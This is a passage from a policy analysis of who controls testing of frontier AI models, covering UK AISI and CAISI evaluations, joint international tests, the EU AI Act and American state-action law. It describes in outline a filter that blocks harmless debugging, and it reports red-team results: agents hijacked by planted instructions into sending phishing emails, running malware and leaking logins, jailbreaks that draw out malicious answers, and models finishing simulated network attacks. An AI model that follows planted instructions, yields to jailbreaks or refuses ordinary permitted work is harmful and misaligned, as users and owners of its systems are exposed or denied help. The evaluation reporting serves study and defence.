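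A much narrower law could require developers to give AISI a model for a fixed period before offering it in Britain, but let them decide whether to release it. This would deal with the access problem without requiring AISI to certify models. Parliament would still have to define what developers must hand over. eWEEK points out that a test could cover the model alone or an agent with tools, passwords and network access. AISI's July incident involved agents that could reach the internet, so a duty limited to the model alone might miss the most dangerous behaviour.

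### Whether a British law could bind American companies

Narayan told MPs that none of the three companies was in Britain "from an incorporation or training point of view", and that this limited what the government could do. He overstated the point for Google DeepMind, which has an American parent company but is headquartered in London.

Countries often require companies headquartered abroad to follow local rules if they want to sell there, and the European Union already imposes duties on developers that offer AI models in its market. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

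The reach of such a law would depend on what triggers the duty. If the duty applied to models offered in Britain, the law would cover a general release such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the government could fine a company that refused to comply or stop it from selling the model. But the law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had given only to American organisations, and it would not cover models that companies use only in their own laboratories.

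Parliament could write a broader law that applied to every advanced model made by any company doing business in Britain, but the American government could forbid American companies to comply. The June export order, for example, would have stopped Anthropic from giving its newest models to AISI's British staff. If a British law had required Anthropic to share them, the company would almost certainly have obeyed the American order, which carried criminal penalties in the country where it does most of its work. It would then have paid the British fine or left the British market.

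A British law would therefore work fairly well against a reluctant company but badly against a determined American government. The September request falls between these cases, because the White House reportedly only asked. If British law had required the companies to give AISI the models, they could have cited that duty in reply. The administration would then have had to drop the matter or issue a formal order, which it might have had to defend in court. The best argument for a statute is probably that it would make informal interference by Washington harder, even if it couldn't stop Washington from interfering altogether.

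The law would also have drawbacks. Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the European Union, so a company might launch there late or not at all. British hospitals and banks would then wait longer for tools that help them find flaws in their software, while attackers elsewhere might already have equivalent ones.

Narayan's other objection was that Britain has "no statutory ambit" over the capable open models coming out of China, which anyone can download. That is a good reason to spend on defences as well, as he recommended, but a weaker reason not to test American models. The strongest American models still have abilities that the open ones lack, and a few months' warning is useful to a hospital that needs to update its systems.

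He preferred to reduce Britain's dependence by building what he called leverage. The government would secure enough AI chips, buy them from more suppliers, and develop British strengths such as chip design, without trying to build its own frontier language model. He expected this to give Britain more influence over the next five years. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should also rely less on early access. It could help British firms that check AI systems, and do more research on subjects such as how to verify and trace what AI agents do. Several other national institutes, including the American one, already use AISI's testing software, Inspect.

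These plans could give Britain more bargaining power without a new law. But Britain already had the world's best-funded institute of this kind, whose software the Americans were using, and still didn't get Mythos 5.1 before its release.

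## Tests of Chinese models, joint tests by several states, and the European Union's powers

The White House could ask Anthropic and OpenAI to keep a model from British testers because the two companies control who gets their models. Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough hardware can test them without the developer's permission. CAISI has repeatedly tested Chinese models this way, and its reports probably give the best public view of what the American testers look for.

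### What CAISI measured

CAISI evaluates Chinese models because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for it, as the South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted. The plan also told CAISI to assess the state of international competition in AI and how widely people use foreign systems. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its first results, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

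Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. In CAISI's simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

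Other findings concerned competition between American and Chinese developers. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and one American model did similar work for 35% less. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

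CAISI has since tested newer models from DeepSeek and from two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). The mix of measures has changed:

| Model and date of report | Hazards and security | Competition | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1, September 2025 | Cyber skill, hijacking, jailbreaks | Performance, cost, downloads | Party narratives |
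| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Cyber skill | Performance, downloads | Censorship in four languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Cyber skill | Performance, months behind, cost | None |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Cyber skill, hijacking, cyber and biology refusals | Performance, US and Chinese trends | None |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with AISI) | Cyber skill, cyber refusals | US and Chinese trends | None |

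The columns overlap a bit, because a model's skill at hacking is a hazard as well as a sign of who leads the race.

The political measure has some value, for example to people who read the news in Chinese. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. But the test uses only the party's talking points, so it can't detect any other slant. CAISI also ran American models through it, and a low score there shows only that they don't repeat Beijing's line.

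### How far behind, and on whose scale

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It got this figure with a method from educational testing called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

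CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as models only two months older. CAISI's estimate of the lag deserves more trust than DeepSeek's, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and the developers couldn't easily have trained on two of them. CAISI's estimate is still an average over five equally weighted fields, and a different mix would give a different lag.

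The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap while an independent index shows a fairly steady one, and suggested that the centre probably has a political agenda. The two results may be easier to reconcile than that, because a lead that stays constant in months grows in points if American models improve faster. An eight-month lead would equal 200 points if those models gained 300 points a year, and 400 points if they gained 600.

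CAISI has also published results unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on the Chinese model. Publishing these results suggests that CAISI isn't simply producing propaganda. I think its measurements are mostly sound, and the American interest shows more in the choice of what to measure and in the announcements.

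### Whose refusals count as good ones

The GLM-5.2 tests most resemble the companies' hazard judgments because they cover which requests a model refuses. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to develop exploits when the user stated no malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

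CAISI wrote the biological questions itself, keeps them private, and counts a refusal as the better result. It scores whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was right, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers would look dangerous. The questions are described only as "sensitive", which is a harder problem. If some fall in the middle category that OpenAI calls high risk dual use, a vaccine laboratory might prefer the model that answers. In that case, the comparison partly measures how closely a Chinese developer follows limits that Americans set on what a model should answer.

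The test conditions also differed. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may add to its commercial service, but tested the American models with their public filters on. CAISI acknowledged that testing the Chinese companies' own services might produce different results. The comparison is fair for judging the risk from an attacker who downloads the weights, and even makes GLM-5.2 look safer than it is, because an attacker can remove the model's refusals. It is of little use to an ordinary customer of Z.ai's service.

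### How the results reached the public

Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". For users outside the United States, American models such as GPT-5 are also foreign AI.

NIST was gentler in 2024 about the jailbreaks that worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noting that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. When it found weaknesses in a Chinese model, it advised buying American. The tests weren't identical, and a change of administration accounts for part of the difference.

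In June 2026 the national cyber director and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Trump's 2 June order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had also made it take down the May announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Yet CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and its report on Kimi K3 came out on 23 July. Either officials made an exception for Chinese models or the halt was looser than the article's anonymous sources suggested.

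The July reports use American models as a baseline, comparing GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But the public learned CAISI's opinion of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 only through Anthropic.

In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the release of open Chinese models as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on China, and compared it to the spread of Huawei's network equipment. It also conceded that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete at the price and performance customers want. A foreign government reading CAISI's warnings about Chinese models will probably keep in mind that Washington would like to sell it an alternative. The hijacking result is still useful to a government that plans to let an AI agent read its email.

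### The British version of the same question

In its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI measured a similar gap, but between open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones. The two open models it presented, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were both Chinese, and the closed ones were American, so the comparison covered much the same products as CAISI's.

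AISI found that the open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On single cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and CAISI reached the same conclusion. On the long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treated this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

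In its report on V4 Pro, CAISI treats the gap as a lead over a rival, while AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. A bank in Jakarta has the same interest in that time as one in London. AISI also said that open weights let users run a model privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no provider can change or withdraw. After what happened to Fable 5 in June, foreign customers may value that last benefit more than they did before.

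AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. V4 Pro was clearly weaker on that network, but its low price means an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

The two institutes then assessed Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had released it as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target for any of 41 flaws, while the most capable models succeeded for 20 on average.

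It did finish The Last Ones in one of ten attempts (the 95% interval for its success rate is about 2% to 40%). So a company was about to give away a model that could sometimes finish that network, three months after Claude Mythos Preview first did. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The main finding, that Kimi K3 is well below the frontier, is true but could mislead. To see the American models' full abilities, the testers switched off their outer safeguards, which the public can't do. An attacker might well choose a weaker model that doesn't refuse over a stronger one that usually does.

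None of this gave either government a say in Moonshot's decision. Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber attacks or safeguards, so CAISI had no publicly explained hazard judgment from Z.ai to check. For open models, the state's test may be the only careful one that outsiders can see, but it comes with no remedy, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

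### Ten institutes and three joint tests

An international network of government institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They formed it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that they changed its mandate and name in December 2025. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, so this name no longer includes "safety" either. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the United Kingdom became its coordinator.

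The network ran joint tests in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States is not on the list of participants for the second or third.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second joint test. The institutes tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in Telugu or Kiswahili as in English. They took 699 English prompts, translated most into nine other languages, and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime such as money laundering, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the models, an AI judge scored the answers, and people who knew each language checked the scores.

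Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would begin with a warning but then give part of the harmful instructions. Answers in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili also contained more made-up content and gibberish, which complicates the scoring because an incoherent answer gives little help with a crime even when the model doesn't refuse. The researchers relied mainly on one run per language and few annotators, so the small differences between languages are weak evidence.

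The third test examined agents rather than conversation. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes two strands. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the second, on cyber attacks. The first strand used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Agents handled only about 40% of the English tasks safely, and the best result for any language was about 57%. Some results in the earlier conversational tests had reached about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the drop suggests that safeguards built for conversation may not work for agents. The AI judges disagreed with human annotators in roughly a quarter of cases, usually by being too lenient.

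In the cyber strand, the testers found that faults in their own virtual machines had interfered with 13 to 40% of the tasks that the models failed. Doubling the amount of text a model could process added almost no successes, though AISI warned that stronger models might make better use of the extra capacity.

These tests were closer to ordinary life than most of what AISI and CAISI do for developers before a launch, since more people will encounter AI-assisted fraud than an AI-assisted pathogen. But they were unlikely to lead a developer to change its hazard threshold. The institutes said they cared more about methods than results, they did not disclose which model had produced which score, and in the second test both models had long been available for anyone to download. No developer seems to have cited the joint tests as a reason for changing a threshold.

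The network's later work has also focused on measurement. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents the network's first guidance, finished around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guidance explains how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper logs, and it builds mainly on a document from the American agency NIST. Agreeing on these methods does not require ten governments to agree on how much danger is acceptable.

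Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency in a companion piece. It recommended that evaluators publish their aims and methods and withhold only dangerous details, such as the questions in a biological test.

### What taking part gave Kenya

Kenya is the network's only African member. In the third test, its researchers wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili, marked the answers and helped analyse the cyber results. Singapore ran the fraud and leakage tests and supplied the marking guides (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). France and South Korea ran their own variations.

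In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examine how much control this kind of participation gives. They work at Oxford, the Centre for AI Security and Access, and the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa. They distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what a test covers, what counts as harm and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, money and model access that the test needs. Design authority has two levels, because an institute may contribute tasks to a test whose rules someone else has written.

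Adan and colleagues examined 12 African projects and every member's documented role in the three joint tests. African researchers often supplied data, languages and tasks while institutions elsewhere kept control of the infrastructure and the framework. Kenya moved from marking answers to designing tasks, but Adan and colleagues found no record of it running a model. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Projects that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent.

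The study draws on only twelve projects and one African institute. It also relies on published documents, which may not record everything an institute did, and Adan and colleagues accept that the division of work doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have repeated the test. Differences in wealth between members don't fully explain the pattern, because the study's example of a body that runs tests designed by others is the EU's AI Office.

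Their main complaint is about control, more than any particular hazard the tests leave out. They also say that a technically good test may not suit the place where people will use the model. They conclude that access has to come with control over priorities, methods, publication and the ability to continue. Kenya's choice to write tasks about phishing doesn't show that Kenyan officials think Britain and America worry too much about pathogens.

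A regulator in Nairobi that wanted to know whether a new model helps people run scams in Kiswahili would still face practical difficulties. To test an open-weight model, it would need computers and staff, which are scarce (Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing power). To test a closed model without safeguards, it would also need the developer's permission, which it might lose if it published findings that embarrassed the developer.

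### A mandate written into law

The European Union doesn't have to rely on permission as much. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, to restrict the model's sale in the EU or to withdraw the model.

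A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. When the Commission asks for access, it has to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons. The company can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Anthropic had no comparable procedure when it lost Fable 5 in June.

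The EU's first threshold is also public. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks. This is the kind of crude public screen that De Mooy suggested for the United States, but it doesn't specify which biological questions a model should refuse.

The EU still relies on companies to define how much risk is unacceptable. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 lets developers show that they meet their duties by writing a safety framework that sets those levels. The code names four risks that they must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Apart from manipulation, the list closely resembles the priorities in London and Washington. A public authority can now decide that a company's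 answer isn't good enough, and the company can challenge that decision.

The AI Office also needs technical skill to use its legal powers well. It was one of only three members to run the cyber evaluations in the network's third joint test, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). This is decent evidence that it can run a test, though the test used open models and benchmarks that others had built. Judging a company's claims about its strongest closed model is harder, and requires people who would notice if the company had supplied a weaker or badly configured version.

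The law also applies only to models that a developer supplies in the EU, whether or not it charges for them, so it has much the same limits as a British testing law would. Giving a model to a few selected European partners would probably count as supplying it, but releasing it only to American organisations probably wouldn't. If Washington again forbade a company to share a model with foreigners, the company could most easily comply by keeping the model off the European market, and the AI Office would then have a right to inspect a model that no European could use.

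## When a state's involvement makes a company's rule public

The European Commission can order a model off the market under a published law, while AISI can only report what it finds. The answers to the five questions place most other cases between these two.

| Case | Who set the threshold | Who measured | Who could overrule the developer | What followed from refusing | Who could see and contest |
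|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary tests, 2024–25 | Companies | Companies, both institutes, private testers | Nobody | Loss of free expert help | Anyone in 2024; mostly company accounts in 2025 |
| Nuclear classifier | Congress and NNSA, in outline | NNSA and Anthropic | Nobody, as to the filter | Nothing, but disclosing secrets is a crime | Public sees headline scores only |
| Biology thresholds | Companies | Companies and private firms, mainly | Nobody | No known penalty | Partial company reports |
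| British cyber tests, 2026 | Companies | AISI and companies | Nobody in Britain | No obvious penalty | Public reports that outsiders can't repeat |
| American covered models | Director of the NSA | NSA, in secret | Nobody, under the order | Officially nothing; perhaps lost contracts | Officials and the developers they tell |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | Anthropic, Amazon, AISI, NSA, CAISI | Commerce secretary | An order with criminal penalties | Mostly the two sides; one customer sued |
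| AISI's access, September 2026 | No hazard threshold at issue | American agencies first | White House, by request | No known penalty | Anonymous press reports |
| Chinese open models | Developers, if anyone | CAISI, once with AISI | Nobody | Developers couldn't refuse | Public reports, some private questions |
| Joint tests | Nobody | The network's institutes | Nobody | Developers couldn't refuse | Published methods, but scores without model names |
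| EU AI Act | The law in part, companies in part | Companies; the AI Office may check | European Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | Developer can go to court |

The consequences of refusing vary most. A developer that turned the institutes away in 2024 would have lost some useful help, whereas Anthropic's refusal in June 2026 brought a legal order the same day. Who set the thresholds varies less, because companies did so in most of the cases. In all the cases, users who disliked a rule could do little more than criticise it or complain, apart from the American customer who sued over Fable 5.

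The table shows where a state was involved, but a rule is quasi-public only if it depends substantially on that involvement. Political scientists and judges have had to decide how much involvement is enough in fields such as carbon accounting, nursing homes and school football.

### Whether the state handed over the task

In *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), Jessica Green distinguishes two ways private bodies come to make rules for others. In delegated authority, a state transfers a task to a private body, which governs on the state's behalf. In entrepreneurial authority, the private body writes its own rules and gets others to adopt them through pressure, persuasion or material benefit. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Green calls delegated authority *de jure*, because it has a legal basis, and entrepreneurial authority *de facto*.

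Green's main example comes from climate policy. Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments agreed that private firms would check carbon offset projects, with a United Nations secretariat to supervise them. Governments agreed less easily about emissions trading in general. Two non-governmental organisations filled that gap with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which became the standard way for companies to count their emissions. Green concludes that states delegate when the powerful ones agree and a strong institution can supervise the work, and that entrepreneurs are more likely to step in when powerful states disagree and the institution is weak or absent.

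By this test, the rules behind the voluntary tests are entrepreneurial, because no state had given Anthropic or OpenAI the job of deciding how much help with hacking is too much. The companies took on that job themselves and got official testers later. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy about six weeks before the British government founded AISI. Green's conditions also fit, since the powerful states have not agreed on how much danger is acceptable and the international network of institutes has kept to questions of measurement. The case adds an example to her theory but does not test it, because her data concern the environment.

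The comparison is a bit loose, though, because Green is describing rules that others adopt, as companies adopt an accounting standard. People who use Claude don't adopt Anthropic's threshold, and may not know about it until the model refuses to answer. They are more like the suppliers in another of her examples, who must meet Walmart's sustainability standards or lose Walmart as a customer.

The nuclear classifier is closer to delegation. Congress had already given the government the job of protecting weapon designs, and NNSA wrote the indicators that Anthropic's filter looks for. But nobody seems to have transferred any legal authority to Anthropic, which built the filter by choice and could presumably switch it off. States also often pick a private agent for its expertise, whereas here the state supplied the expertise to a company that had access to the conversations.

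Fable 5 fits neither category well. Anthropic wrote the release rule, the Commerce Department stopped it from acting on that rule, and the company then resumed its role under conditions the department set. No one delegated authority to Anthropic at first, but by July it was deciding what Fable 5 could do partly because the department had let it.

The clearest delegation is in the EU's code of practice, which leaves developers to define the level of risk that is unacceptable. A public body has therefore passed part of a public task to private companies but kept the power to reject their definitions. Green found similar arrangements in a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002. States delegated some tasks to private bodies throughout the century, but not many, and controlled those bodies carefully.

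### Governing through willing companies

Green asks where a company's authority came from. But a state can also influence a company that acquired its authority independently. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) explains how this works through *orchestration*, in which a government or other body enlists a willing intermediary to pursue a shared goal and steers it with support instead of commands. The same four scholars had worked out the idea for international organisations in a book chapter, *Orchestration* (2015). Like AISI and CAISI, such organisations often can't order anyone to do anything.

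Material support makes the intermediary better at its work, while ideational support, such as guidance, formal approval or political endorsement, makes others more likely to accept what the intermediary does. The orchestrator can attach conditions to either kind, which gives it some influence. In delegation, by contrast, the governing body must be able to grant authority and take it away.

Orchestration describes the voluntary tests rather well. The institutes gave the companies material support, in the form of months of expert attacks on their safeguards, and allowed them to mention the testing in public. AISI could persuade the companies but had no power to command them. Abbott and colleagues add that orchestration suits a government that wants to avoid blame, since it can point to the intermediary's independence. AISI disclaimed responsibility for release decisions in its founding paper,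 which made blame easier for the government to avoid, whether or not ministers intended that.

The orchestration account of what goes wrong fits AI less well. It assumes that an orchestrator picks intermediaries who share its goals and then has to put up with their weaknesses. In post-war Kosovo, for example, foreign donors worked with multi-ethnic groups that wanted reconciliation but had little influence over either side. Governments face nearly the reverse problem with AI. Only a handful of companies can build the strongest models, so officials have to work with them whatever their goals are. These companies are very capable, but they also want to sell the models.

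Abbott and colleagues note that when suppliers are scarce, governments rarely cancel a weapons contract, even after long delays, because they have nobody else to turn to. The contract is still formally a delegation, but officials have to coax the contractor. The same scarcity weakens AISI's position, since its main sanction is to stop helping. When AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, it could not have someone else build Claude.

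The nuclear classifier is probably the purest example of orchestration among the cases. Anthropic and NNSA both wanted to keep bomb designs out of circulation, and neither could force the other to take part. According to Abbott and colleagues, governments use intermediaries partly to reach people they can't easily reach themselves. NNSA has knowledge that Anthropic lacks about which questions are worrying, but only Anthropic can see who is asking Claude.

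With Fable 5, the American government went from giving support to giving orders. This sequence also has a far harsher precedent in the article. British indirect rule in Sierra Leone began with inducements to local rulers and ended with the suppression of those who wouldn't cooperate. The Commerce Department later returned to a cooperative arrangement rather than taking over Anthropic's job, but it kept the right to reimpose the controls, so Anthropic's cooperation was less voluntary than before.

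The American framework for covered models shows another attraction of orchestration. A licensing law would have had to pass Congress, but Trump could set up a voluntary scheme by executive order. Abbott and colleagues observe that bypassing possible opponents is a common reason to orchestrate, because people who might block a formal delegation often notice too late. There is no evidence that this was Trump's reason, and his earlier objections to anything that might slow American companies would explain a voluntary scheme just as well.

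### When American courts treat a private decision as the state's

The US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so anyone who uses it to challenge a company's decision has to show that the decision was in some sense the government's own. Lawyers call this state action. No court appears to have ruled on whether a developer's hazard rule qualifies, so any answer has to come by analogy. Several of the leading cases concern state governments, but courts ask much the same question about federal agencies.

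The standard test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982). In 1975 a committee of doctors at a private nursing home in New York decided that two patients didn't need the level of care they received and should move to a cheaper home. Officials prepared to cut payments for their care. The patients sued, and their case grew to cover other transfers that homes or doctors ordered without a hearing.

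New York licensed and subsidised these homes and paid the medical expenses of more than 90% of their patients. It required doctors to fill in official forms and could fine homes that kept patients who didn't need to be there. The Court still held that the transfers were private decisions. A state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it has used coercive power or given "such significant encouragement, either overt or covert" that the law must treat the choice as its own. Approving or tolerating the decision is not enough. The transfer decisions rested on medical judgments, and the state had not written the medical standards.

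On this test the voluntary programme is clearly private. The institutes had no coercive power, and the companies applied thresholds they had written themselves. A published endorsement would change little, because approving a private decision doesn't make it the state's. Paying for nine in ten patients didn't make the state responsible for their transfers, so a few weeks of free red-teaming by the institutes wouldn't make it responsible for OpenAI's refusals.

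The nuclear classifier is a harder case because the government did supply the standard. NNSA's indicators determine which conversations look dangerous, whereas New York left that kind of judgment to doctors. But supplying a standard doesn't compel anyone to use it, and Anthropic volunteered. The criminal penalties for disclosing Restricted Data add some pressure, but the Court gave no weight to New York's fines because they didn't dictate what should happen to any particular patient. The Atomic Energy Act similarly doesn't specify which conversations Anthropic should flag.

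Under *Blum*, state action can also be shown if a private body has used a power that traditionally belongs only to the state. Although keeping nuclear secrets may be such a power, declining to answer a question about them is not, because private individuals such as physics teachers can do that too.

The order that took Fable 5 offline needs no test to count as government action, because a cabinet secretary signed it. The stricter classifier that followed is a harder case. Suppose an American programmer objects that it blocked her harmless debugging. She can show coercion, because the government cut off the product and restored it only after Anthropic agreed to conditions. She can also quote Lutnick's claim that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve" the model.

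But *Blum* requires the state to be responsible for the specific conduct she complains about. The known conditions required Anthropic to find and fix security risks, not to block routine debugging, and Anthropic set the wide safety margin itself. Her best hope would be to obtain negotiating records showing that officials had insisted on that margin. Without such evidence she would probably lose. She would also need to identify a constitutional right that the block had violated, and it isn't obvious that people have a right to a chatbot's help with their code.

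### When the government encourages a search

A complaint about searches would be stronger. Safeguards can scan users' conversations for signs of danger as well as refuse requests, and the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government or its agents. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Assn* shows how the amendment can apply to a search by a private company.

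The Federal Railroad Administration linked alcohol or drugs to at least 21 significant train accidents that killed 25 people between 1972 and 1983. In 1985 it required railways to take blood and urine samples after serious accidents. It also allowed, but did not require, them to order breath or urine tests in other situations, such as after a driver was caught speeding. The government argued that ordering the optional tests was the railways' private decision.

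The Court disagreed. The regulations overrode any state laws and union agreements that hindered testing, and gave the agency a right to some of the results. Railways could not bargain away their power to test, and workers who refused had to leave their duties. The Court saw these as clear signs of the government's "encouragement, endorsement, and participation". It did not treat the new tests as private, even though the railways had enforced their own rules on drinking for about a century.

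AI developers also had their own rules before governments took an interest. *Skinner* would give a user little basis for challenging the voluntary safeguard tests, since the institutes attacked the filters themselves and did not need to search the public's conversations. The nuclear classifier does search them, using the government's description of what to look for. But the government does not seem to share in the results, since Anthropic kept its users' conversations from NNSA. If Anthropic began routinely passing flagged conversations to the agency, its situation would be much closer to that of the railways.

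The Fable 5 settlement is already closer to state action, because Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and the department kept the power to punish it if it doesn't. A court would want to know whether Anthropic now searches conversations it would otherwise have left alone, and whether officials receive anything about individual users. The public terms don't settle either point. A challenger who proved that the government was responsible for the searches could still lose. In *Skinner*, the Court found the government responsible for the tests but upheld the regulations.

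### Officials inside a private body

Some private bodies count as public because of the people who run them. *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001, reprinted by FindLaw) concerned a private school that had written to incoming pupils and their parents about spring football practice. The association that runs school sport in Tennessee treated this as improper recruiting. It fined the school $3,000, put its athletic programme on probation for four years and barred its football and boys' basketball teams from the playoffs for two years.

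The association was a private corporation and no school had to join, but about 290 of its roughly 345 members were public schools. Public school officials held every voting seat on its governing committees at the time, and its staff could join the state pension scheme. The Court held, five to four, that the association was a state actor because public officials were so thoroughly "entwined" in its work. This was enough even if the state had not coerced or encouraged the penalty.

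None of the AI cases comes close to this. CAISI's staff have no votes on OpenAI's safety committee, and no minister sits on Anthropic's board. The testers met often with both companies, but each organisation made its own decisions. The same is true of NNSA's work on the classifier and of the June talks about Fable 5. That could change if developers set up a joint body to run Anthropic's proposed severity scale and gave officials most of its seats.

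Even then, it would matter which government the officials came from. In an earlier case, the Court refused to treat the national college sports association as an arm of Nevada, because several hundred institutions shaped its rules and most had no connection to that state. An AI standards body with members from ten countries could make a similar argument.

The association's history is also relevant to the word "voluntary". Tennessee's education board formally designated the association as the regulator of school sport in 1972 and dropped the designation in 1996, a year after a court ruled against it. The majority thought only the wording had changed, and that the board now acknowledged the relationship "by winks and nods". An American court would therefore look past the statement in Trump's order that it creates no mandatory licensing, and ask how officials actually treat a developer that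 stays out of the scheme.

### When a request is really a threat

A person can also sue the officials who pressured a company instead of the company itself. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers and banks in New York. According to the NRA's complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing certain unrelated breaches of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters encouraging companies to review their ties with such groups. Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA.

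Officials may argue for their views as forcefully as they like. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the courts' task as drawing fine lines between attempts to convince and attempts to coerce. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Vullo's conduct would have been coercive if, in context, it "could be reasonably understood to convey a threat of adverse government action" in order to punish or suppress speech. Relevant facts include the official's powers, the words used and how the company reacted. An offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat. The Court had to assume the allegations were true, so it did not decide what Vullo had actually said.

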